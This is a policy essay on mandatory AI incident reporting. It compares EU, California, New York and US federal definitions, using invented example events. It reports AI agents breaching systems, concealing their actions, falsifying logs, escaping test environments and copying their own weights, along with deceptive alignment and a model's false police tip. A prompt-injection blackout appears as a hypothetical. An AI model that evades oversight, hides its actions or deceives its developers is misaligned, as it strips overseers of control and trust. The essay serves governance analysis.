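# Mandatory AI incident reporting as a low-regret source of warning evidence

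## What is AI incident reporting, and why might it be a low-regret policy?

AI incident reporting is the practice of telling an outside body, usually a government agency, that an AI system has caused harm or could have caused it. Aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and several other dangerous industries already have such reporting systems, but they are new in AI. Wei and Heim (2025) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted a duty to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. California and New York have since passed their own laws. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that in October 2026 a White House task force declared that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents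 involving their models.

Governments are weighing these duties while experts still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench useless or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts the danger of waiting more sharply. If AI progress is extremely rapid, and if systems commonly appear to share their developers' aims while pursuing others (researchers call this deceptive alignment), there may be too little time to prepare once the danger is plain. The same passage warns that preparation has costs and that the risk may never materialise.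 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the dilemma as a starting point for state policy.

A legal duty to report incidents looks like a way around the dilemma, because it commits a government to fairly little and produces some of the evidence the government lacks.

### How a reporting system works

Wei and Heim list seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make: the system's goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident it covers (safety, rights or security), how far a risk has to develop before anyone reports it, whether the law requires reporting, who learns the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does after receiving a report.

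A hypothetical example illustrates the question of how far a risk has to develop. A software company sells clinics an AI agent that renews repeat prescriptions. When a patient's record fails to load, the agent copies the dose from the most similar record it can find instead of stopping. This flaw is already a hazard, a condition of a system that could lead to an incident. A clinic with an unreliable records server then connects the agent to its live prescribing system, so the flaw can now affect real prescriptions. Wei and Heim call this stage a situation. When the server fails, the agent orders ten times the proper dose of a blood thinner, but the pharmacist notices and phones the clinic. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Later, the same error happens at a busier pharmacy, nobody notices, and the patient is hospitalized with internal bleeding. Wei and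 Heim call this last stage a harm event.

Their working definition of "incident" covers near misses and harm events but not the two earlier stages, and they note that no consensus definition exists. Laws tend to be narrower, and usually attach duties only to serious incidents, those above a threshold of severity such as death, grave injury or disruption of critical infrastructure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act defines "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. A duty on that model could cover the hospital admission but would miss the pharmacist's phone call three weeks earlier, which contained the same information about the flaw.

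AI agents have led to a new category of incident, the control incident. US federal guidance of October 2026, as Hoefer describes it, defines this as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator imposed. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The prescribing agent probably wouldn't qualify, since it made its mistake within its assigned task, but an agent that gave itself access to a second clinic's records would.

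The example also shows why it matters who reports. The company could have found the hazard by testing, but only the clinic knows how often its server fails. The pharmacist knows about the near miss, and the hospital that treats the patient may never learn that software wrote the prescription. Wei and Heim describe a similar problem with farm pesticides, where harm can turn up far from whoever sprayed the field. The American system for reporting pesticide incidents draws on farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals, most state governments and several federal agencies. Wei and Heim think AI may need a similarly wide range of sources, because a model passes through many firms before it reaches the person it harms.

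### Compulsory and voluntary reports

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, distinguish three channels for incident reporting. Mandatory reporting legally requires organisations to report defined events, usually to a government agency and within a deadline. Voluntary reporting invites individuals and groups to submit reports, often under published guidelines. Citizen reporting accepts reports from the public, journalists and watchdog organisations.

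Dixon and Frase, writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argue that voluntary, mandatory and citizen reporting each fall short alone. American health care relied on voluntary reports, which missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. A mandate covers only the organisations and events that the law names. In 2024, Dixon and Frase found just two organisations actively collecting AI incident reports from citizens, and Wei and Heim add that the public databases often lack the details needed to learn from a failure. Dixon and Frase therefore propose a hybrid: a mandate for defined incidents, voluntary and citizen reporting for everything else, one standard format, and an independent board to investigate significant cases. Aviation already combines channels in a similar way. Wei and Heim count at least eight separate voluntary programmes at the US Federal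 Aviation Administration alone, for pilots, air traffic controllers, technicians and others.

A harder choice is whether reports should help developers and regulators learn how to prevent future failures or be used to hold those who caused past failures accountable. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both, because the two goals require conflicting designs. A firm that expects to be fined for what it reveals has a reason to reveal little. Hoefer notes that an AI developer's candid report may contain facts that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want, such as what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. One remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that shields a reporter from some penalties or liability for what a timely report reveals.

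The same fear can also be an argument for mandatory reporting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that lawyers already advise companies against putting dangers in writing, and firms that disclose voluntarily can pick the facts that flatter them. The paper argues that the law should require documentation and expose it to outside scrutiny. The two arguments are compatible up to a point. A mandate can get a report filed, but how candid the report is depends a good deal on what the firm expects to happen next.

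### Should rules wait for stronger evidence?

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. Others hold stronger versions of this view. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed departing from existing regulation until researchers understand what AI adds to the risks of ordinary computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, wrote that there is no past data for calibrating predictions of catastrophe from AI as capable as people. The case for waiting rests on the first half of the evidence dilemma, which is that if lawmakers write a rule before they understand a danger, it may target the wrong thing and may be hard to repeal.

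Casper and colleagues collect these statements and object to them. They accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that the evidence now available is skewed and that waiting does nothing to correct it. Companies choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft patched the product but never published a report on the choices that had led to the behaviour. Researchers study effects that are easy to measure and neglect the rest. A disaster without precedent doesn't show up in past records; the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. The AI industry also funds or employs many of the people who produce the evidence. They compare the situation with tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

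The comparison with tobacco is the weaker part of their case. It shows that an industry can stall by demanding evidence, but not that the people now asking for evidence about AI are stalling. Tobacco is also an example whose outcome everyone already knows. Bing Chat is better evidence because a reporting duty could have produced the kind of information that was missing, if the duty covered abusive chatbots, which is far from certain.

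The central step in the argument is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues concede that thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that if a process rule generates information, a lack of information is a reason to adopt it sooner.

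Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for this second kind of rule, among them government AI institutes, model registration, third-party risk assessments and whistleblower protection. The fifteenth is incident reporting, which would require developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to document and report substantial incidents promptly. Most of the other documents on the list describe what a developer has built, or what it expects or plans to do. An incident report records something that went wrong, so it is one of the few items that could show that the developer's expectations were mistaken. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues found that Brazil and the EU had such a requirement and that Canada, China, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States did not. The count depends on how one defines an incident. Five months later, Wei and Heim included China, which obliges providers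 to report illegal content, and listed Brazil's scheme as a proposal.

Casper and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that reporting is a burden. They reply that paperwork is less burdensome than prohibitions and that the large developers have already promised to do much of it. The second is that information gathered now will lead to heavier regulation later. They reply that if it does, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. That reply holds only when the information is sound. A hundred alarming reports could come from a thousand uses of a product or from a billion. To turn a count into a rate, a regulator needs a denominator, which is the amount of use behind the reports (flights, prescriptions, miles driven, runs of an agent). It also needs an estimate of reporting completeness, the share of reportable events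 that people actually report. Without these, a reporting duty could push policy in the wrong direction by causing too much alarm or too little.

The two camps are closer on incident reporting than on regulation in general. Casper and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the 2024 article by Bommasani and his co-authors also calls for incident reporting, though it gives regulators no particular role. In 2025 Bommasani led a further article in *Science* with 19 co-authors, including Narayanan. In *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), he said the article's key idea was to use policy to speed up the production of evidence. Daniel Ho, a co-author of both articles, also wrote Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) with Lindsey Gailmard and Drew Spence. That brief argues,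 to people who fear too much regulation, that reports let policymakers act only where gaps exist, and that a system can start small, without a new agency or massive spending. However, someone can support incident reporting without supporting a legal duty to report, and a duty with heavy penalties and a wide scope might itself count as highly committal.

### Five hypotheses about the danger

Whether the reports would be worth having depends on how AI causes severe harm, if it does. Serious views on this fall roughly into five risk hypotheses.

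1. Modest harm: AI systems go on making mistakes, some of them costly, but the harms stay limited, and developers, courts and existing regulators correct them.
2. Growing misuse: people use AI for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons, and the damage increases as the systems improve.
3. Gradual loss of control: AI systems slip out of human control by degrees, and smaller, visible failures of the same kind come first.
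4. Abrupt or concealed loss of control: the systems escape control suddenly, or hide what they are doing until it is too late, and few precursors reach anyone's notice.
5. Diffuse harm: the damage spreads so thinly across so many people that each case is too small to look like an incident.

More than one of these severe possibilities can be true at once, and misuse is the best documented. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI, although there is still limited systematic data on how common AI-assisted fraud and similar crimes are.

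Loss of control divides experts far more. In a February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. By September, after AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, a United Nations scientific panel co-chaired by Bengio was much more worried. Part of the shift may come from a broader definition. The February report reserved the term for systems outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the panel applied it wherever humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The breach fits the gradual hypothesis, since it was a visible failure that people eventually stopped. But the panel also warned that current training methods can lead agents to conceal their actions,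 which fits the fourth hypothesis.

Systems that count events have trouble capturing diffuse harm. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, and that a small share of the tens of millions of people who use AI companion apps show signs of increased loneliness. No single conversation that contributes to these effects is an incident. Sidhu and colleagues observe that providers may be unable to detect such harms, so discovery depends on the people affected, and that the field has no agreed way to count harm that one model spreads across many users. Automated monitoring can miss even ordinary faults. In one analysis of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, humans rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

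### What would make the duty low-regret

Regret is how much worse a government's chosen policy does than the best policy for the world as it turns out to be. A low-regret policy has small regret under every hypothesis considered.

The argument that mandatory reporting is a low-regret policy rests on its effects under each hypothesis. If harm stays modest, the government and developers have paid for some forms and staff, and the record helps to show that heavier rules are unnecessary. If misuse grows, the reports supply some of the missing data. If people gradually lose control of AI, regulators learn of the precursors while there is still time to respond. In the two remaining cases, reporting achieves much less but need not cost much more. On this reasoning, mandatory reporting could give early warning of a catastrophe and at worst wastes a modest amount of money.

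A report prevents nothing until somebody acts on it, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points to evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any observable response. A reporting law could also lead a government to postpone stronger measures. If humans abruptly lost control of AI, the best policy might have been strict limits on the most capable systems, and a government that had put off those limits because it already had a reporting law would greatly regret the delay. The low-regret claim is therefore much easier to defend when reporting adds to other precautions than when it replaces them.

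The value of the reports also depends on how well they distinguish between hypotheses. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence if the danger is real by its probability if it is not. A report that is four times as probable in a dangerous world as in a safe one has a ratio of four, while a report with a ratio of one is not evidence either way. A warning signal is a report, or a pattern of reports, with a ratio above one that arrives in time to act. The invented prescribing error would be a good warning about that product but a poor one about loss of control, since clumsy software would occur in both safe and dangerous worlds. Reports of agents that switch off their own logging would probably be stronger evidence of loss of control.

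A year without any reported control incidents does little to show whether AI is safe or AI systems are hiding their actions well, because an absence of reports is roughly as likely in either case.

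## Which AI incidents must be reported, and how is an incident defined?

As of December 2026, few of the duties to report AI incidents are both broad and in force. The European Union has postponed the wider of its two duties until the end of 2027. California's duty is in force but covers only a handful of extreme events, and New York's starts on 1 January 2027. The United States has no general federal duty. The laws also define "incident" differently, and the definition a government picks largely determines which warnings it can expect to receive.

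### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act requires two groups of companies to report incidents. The first group provides high-risk AI systems, which are either parts of regulated products such as medical devices or systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, policing, border control and critical infrastructure. The second provides general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which in practice are the most capable ones.

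Both duties concern a "serious incident". Article 3(49) of the Act, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance, defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several kinds of harm. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an unofficial copy of the law, lists four:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health
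- disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of the legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 sets the reporting procedure for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 73* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened or, in some cases, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. It must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" of people's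 rights. A provider that lacks the full facts may send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

Some harms are reported under other laws. If a high-risk system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires a report only for breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to sensitive-use systems whose providers already have an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law. An injury caused by an AI-driven infusion pump would therefore appear in the records for medical devices. This spares companies from filing twice, but it also spreads reports of AI failures across several registers, so a fault that two industries share could look like an isolated problem in each.

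Nobody has to file an Article 73 report yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the package postponed the obligations for sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same new date for the reporting duty, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

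Those dates follow indirectly from the amended timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. The timetable delays the rules that classify systems as high-risk and impose requirements on them. It doesn't mention the chapter that contains Article 73, so that article seems to have begun to apply with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. But until the classification rules apply, there are no high-risk systems for it to cover. The timetable also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A hiring tool that a private firm launched in 2026 and never significantly redesigned might therefore never come under the reporting duty.

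Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to fine these providers only began in August 2026.

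Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but a provider may rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55. The safety chapter, as printed in *AI Act Documents*, gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. An initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company can leave the analysis of root causes to later reports, which are due at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, with a final report due within 60 days after that.

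Signatories also agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell other firms and users how to report them. These commitments address the problem that a model's provider is often far from where the harm occurs.

The Code calls for much less reporting of near misses, which it defines as situations in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. It calls for data on near misses only where a company can reasonably connect them with a serious incident that did occur, so the regulator may not learn of these warnings until after that incident.

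### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These "frontier developers" must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must report it within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

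Four kinds of event qualify as reportable incidents. The first two are the developer losing control of a model and someone gaining unauthorised access to its weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), but these count only if they cause death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert safety controls.

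According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law sets a high threshold for catastrophe, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crime that a model commits autonomously, or loss of control. The statute's clause on deception excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, and requires that the behaviour show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

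Every frontier developer has to report, but only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, face the fine of up to $1 million per violation. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, so the public will have to rely on summaries. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering trade secrets and security. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual report to the legislature as due on 1 January 2027. The reporting rules appear to stand as the governor approved them on 29 September 2025, the date given in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

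New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the day California's first annual report is due. When Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced the law in December 2025, it said developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

The table sets out the three duties whose rules are most settled.

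| | EU: high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55 and Code) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Trigger | Serious incident (four kinds of harm) | Serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incident |
| Who reports | Provider | Provider | Frontier developer |
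| To whom | National market surveillance authority or AI Office | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | "Without undue delay"; under the Code 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Penalty | Mainly a matter for national law | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
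| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public-records requests; officials may pass reports on |

None of the three is a full safe harbour. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports the Commission's position that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but questions whether this will hold in practice. Even if it holds, an injured person's lawyer could presumably still use the facts in the report.

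All three deadlines start when someone notices the incident, so a company that monitors its systems poorly can meet them and still report an incident months after it occurred. This happened in 2026, when one of Anthropic's models sent the police a false tip and the company took more than two months to detect it.

### The federal position in the United States

The broadcaster CNA surveyed American law on 16 September 2026 and found no general requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Older laws cover some cases. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its products are. But a developer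 that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to tell anyone if there has been no breach, no loss to investors and no injured consumer.

Members of Congress, including Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, have introduced bills to change this. According to CNA, one bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". A Senate bill would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA. Because that bill would bind companies as government contractors, it would not cover a developer that sells nothing to the military.

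The White House has gone further in words. In October its task force, named the Super Intelligence Force because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", demanded immediate disclosure. Hoefer recounts that a few days after the demand, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a process for companies to follow. Hoefer mentions no penalty for a developer that stays silent. Without a general reporting statute, the demand seems to rest on political pressure, which may still influence developers a good deal when the government is also a customer.

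The day after Michael's appointment, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and the last three concern reporting. According to Frances Green, a lawyer writing in National Law Review, a developer should notify the parties whose systems its agents compromised, meet whatever legal duties apply, and then voluntarily send NIST and the NSA information about control incidents and near misses. Reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, instead of only listing the systems it damaged.

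Green expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. If courts adopt that benchmark, ignoring the guidance could count against a company in a negligence suit, so the guidance may gain some force without a new statute. That would take years and would mostly affect companies whose agents had already hurt someone who could sue.

China's reporting duty has a different purpose. Its August 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI services to report illegal content and to give users a channel for reporting problems, as Wei and Heim describe. A government may learn something about misuse from such reports, but they are unlikely to contain much about a model that escapes its developer's control unless the model also produces illegal text.

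### Harm, mechanism and potential harm

A legal definition of an incident can be based on the damage done, the way the system failed, or what could have happened. Most of the rules above combine these criteria, and how they combine them matters more for early warning than the length of the reporting deadline.

The EU's four harms are the clearest example of a reporting trigger based on damage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, drew up a similar list in 2024. Under its definition, an AI incident is any event, circumstance or series of events in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from developing or using an AI system or from a malfunction in one. The harms are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities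 or the environment. The OECD sets no minimum severity for an ordinary incident, while the EU requires "serious" harm in three of its four categories.

Damage is relatively easy to verify because a hospital admission or a blackout leaves records, and someone other than the developer usually knows about it. Reports of damage should provide reasonably good warning if the danger is modest harm or growing misuse, because earlier injuries can be a warning of later ones. They would be close to useless for an abrupt loss of control, since the first report might describe the catastrophe itself.

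The OECD also defines an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident. This is broader than Wei and Heim's definition, which covers only a flaw that has not yet produced an event. The OECD's definition covers both the flaw in the prescribing agent and the tenfold dose that the pharmacist caught. It is the natural trigger for early warning, but almost any capable system could plausibly lead to harm, so a legal duty to report every OECD hazard would need some further limit.

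In one case, EU law requires reporting of harm that is likely but has not yet occurred. A "widespread infringement", which must be reported to the authorities within two days, includes an unlawful act that is *likely* to harm the collective interests of individuals. This might cover some of the diffuse harms that would not show up in a count of injuries, but only if the conduct is illegal, and a companion app that slowly makes its users lonelier may not break any law.

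The third approach defines an incident by how the system failed, regardless of whether anyone was hurt. The October guidance on control incidents is the fullest example. Under it, an incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that breach the operator's explicit or implicit limits, whether in development, testing or use. NIST, NSA and CISA contrast this with an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source, and the incident need not involve hacking. For example, an agent that moves money without authority or operates machinery it was told to leave alone would qualify.

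A control near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". It concerns loss of control, so it isn't equivalent to the pharmacist's phone call. An agent can produce a control near miss without coming close to hurting anyone, for example by finding an open route out of its test environment just before engineers close it.

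An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If someone hides a command in a web page that an agent reads (prompt injection), or secretly trains a model to misbehave when it receives a particular signal, the guidance treats the resulting action as instructed. Such an action therefore does not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

There is a good reason for this exclusion. An agent that obeys a hidden command shows that attackers can fool it, and agents would be open to such attacks whether or not they tended to escape control on their own. Mixing the two kinds of event would pull the likelihood ratio of the reports towards one. But under the misuse hypothesis, the exclusion leaves out the events a government most wants to hear about. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the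 security firm Mitiga calls it a blind spot for the organisations that agents damage. (His company sells security services to such organisations.) A developer also may not know for weeks whether anyone had tampered with the agent's inputs, and until then it doesn't know whether it has a control incident to report.

Other guidance may fill the gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its general advice on incident response and may add a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Someone would then have to decide which of the two sets of guidance covers each event.

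California combines the approaches in a way that loses much of the benefit. The law covers stolen weights and loss of control, two mechanisms that safety researchers worry about, but requires companies to report them only after a death or an injury. Reporting stolen weights is most urgent in the first hours, when a government might still trace the thieves or warn likely targets. Nobody can reliably recover the files once someone has copied them. Only the clause on deception applies before anyone is hurt, and it also has conditions.

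The EU's Code has the opposite problem. Its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. But the Code's glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definition of any term that both use, and the Act defines a serious incident by its four harms. Suppose a model copies its weights to an outside server and the developer deletes them an hour later. Under the Code's timetable, the developer should apparently report this within five days, but a lawyer could argue that no serious incident has occurred because none of the four harms has. That argument seems to defeat the purpose of the provision, but a company that would prefer not to report could still use it.

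### Five invented events under four definitions

The grid applies four of these definitions to five invented events. Each entry shows only whether the event fits the definition, not whether anyone has to report it. The OECD's definitions impose no duty to report, and the federal ones are voluntary.

| Invented event | OECD | EU serious incident (Article 3(49)) | California critical safety incident | Federal control incident |
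|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prescribing agent orders ten times the proper dose and the patient is hospitalized | Incident | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| A pharmacist catches the same error in time | Hazard | No | No | Probably not |
| During training, an agent uses a forbidden server and falsifies its log to hide this; engineers stop it and no outsider is affected | Probably a hazard | No | Perhaps | Yes |
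| Human thieves copy the weights of a frontier model and have not yet used them | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| A hidden command in an email makes a power company's agent black out a town for six hours; nobody is hurt | Incident | Unclear | No | No |

No event fits all four definitions. The patient's hospitalization counts as an incident in Europe but not, or probably not, under either American definition. Roughly the reverse is true of the agent that falsified its log. A company working in both places could file a report on each event even though no single authority required both.

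The falsified log is probably the best warning of the five if the danger is gradual loss of control. Under the EU's definition it isn't a serious incident, because the engineers stopped it. California's definition covers it only if the episode shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the developer will be the first to judge that. The federal definition clearly covers it, but reporting is voluntary.

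The theft of model weights is the oddest case in the table. Wei and Heim left security incidents, in which outsiders compromise an AI system, out of their study of safety and rights incidents. The OECD's definition has a similar boundary, since it covers what an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to, and a burglary at a data centre is not obviously any of these. Under the EU's definition, the theft could count as serious harm to property, though the owner still has its copy. California's definition applies only once someone is injured, and the federal one requires an agent that acted on its own. The theft could matter a great deal if misuse is the main danger, because a criminal could run the stolen model without the developer's safeguards. Cybersecurity law may cover the theft, but it would then be recorded as one data breach among many.

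The EU requires a disruption of critical infrastructure to be both serious and *irreversible*, and it is unclear whether the town's six-hour blackout was irreversible. One reading is that a power cut is reversed once engineers restore the supply, so the blackout would not count. Another is that the lost hours cannot be undone, but then every disruption is irreversible and the word adds nothing. Neither reading seems to be what the drafters wanted.

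### What vague words do to the count

Every definition needs some open-ended terms, because lawmakers can't foresee all the ways AI will fail. But companies then make the first decision about whether an incident must be reported, and they will interpret those terms differently.

"Indirectly" is the most important word in the EU's definition. Imagine a triage tool that ranks patients in an emergency department. It rates a man's chest pain as minor, a nurse agrees, and he has a heart attack in the waiting room. The tool may have led to the harm, or the nurse might have made the same decision without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two vendors sell identical tools to similar hospitals, and that each tool is used in 400 cases a year that end in serious harm. The tool's advice was wrong in 40 of those cases, and in four of the 40 the staff say they would have acted differently without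 it. A vendor that reads "indirectly" narrowly files four reports, while one that reports all the wrong advice files 40. The regulator then receives ten times as many reports about one tool as about the other, although the tools are identical. If a cautious vendor reports all 400 cases, nine in ten of its reports describe a patient whom the tool assessed correctly.

So one company can report too few incidents and another too many because they interpret the same word differently. The regulator can't correct for this by dividing by the amount of use, since usage is equal in the example. It would have to know how each company interprets the law.

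The word "significant" leaves similar room for interpretation in the federal definition. An agent in a long training run may try many actions that its controls block. A developer could count every attempt, only the successful ones, or only the successful ones that involved something important. NIST, NSA and CISA list incident severity scores among the areas for future work, and for now ask each organisation to set its own criteria and scoring. That is sensible advice for running a laboratory, but it makes incident counts hard to compare. If one laboratory shares 200 control incidents in a year and another shares five, the difference is weak evidence of which has the more dangerous agents.

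The test for a control near miss, a "reasonably foreseeable" risk, is flawed because what a company can foresee depends partly on how hard it looks. A developer that analyses every route by which an agent could escape will recognise more close calls, and so have more to report, than one that does no such analysis. If outsiders read a high count as a sign of danger, the more careful developer will look worse.

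Even "uninstructed", which the guidance defines, leaves a gap. Suppose a customer innocently asks a company's agent for something beyond the limits the company has set, and the agent does it. Because the customer is neither the operator nor an adversary, the action is uninstructed if the definition is read literally, even though the customer explicitly asked for it.

Whether companies report too much or too little depends on the incentives around the definition. A fine for failing to report encourages a company to send in doubtful cases, which then take up the regulator's time. Fear that a report will be used in court encourages it to read the definition narrowly. Because the federal practices are voluntary, companies face no fine but still have that fear, so the practices will probably produce too few reports.

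The size of the errors is harder to establish. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2024, identifies the difficulty of assessing the threshold for a serious incident uniformly as one of the law's key problems, particularly for high-risk systems. Any government could measure this cheaply before its reporting duty starts by having several compliance officers independently classify the same hundred event descriptions, then calculating how often they agreed beyond chance. Low agreement would show that differences between companies' incident counts reflected legal interpretation as much as differences in their products.

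Guidance with worked examples would narrow the range, and the AI Act required the Commission to produce some for Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft the following month, as the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) records, and Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft after the Omnibus had passed. The delay has done little harm so far because the duty has been postponed. For general-purpose models, where the duty already applies, the Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes as a set of fields to fill in. A template makes reports easier to compare, but it is much less help to a company deciding whether to file one.

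A stricter remedy would define some triggers by facts an engineer can check, such as whether an agent connected to a network outside its approved list or whether a copy of the weights left secure storage. Two companies are far more likely to agree on such facts than on whether an incident was significant. These triggers would work best alongside elastic ones like "significant", because a fixed list misses any failure its drafters did not imagine. They also depend on records the agent cannot alter, unlike the log that the agent in the third row of the grid falsified.

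## How did the rules work when AI agents overstepped their limits in 2026?

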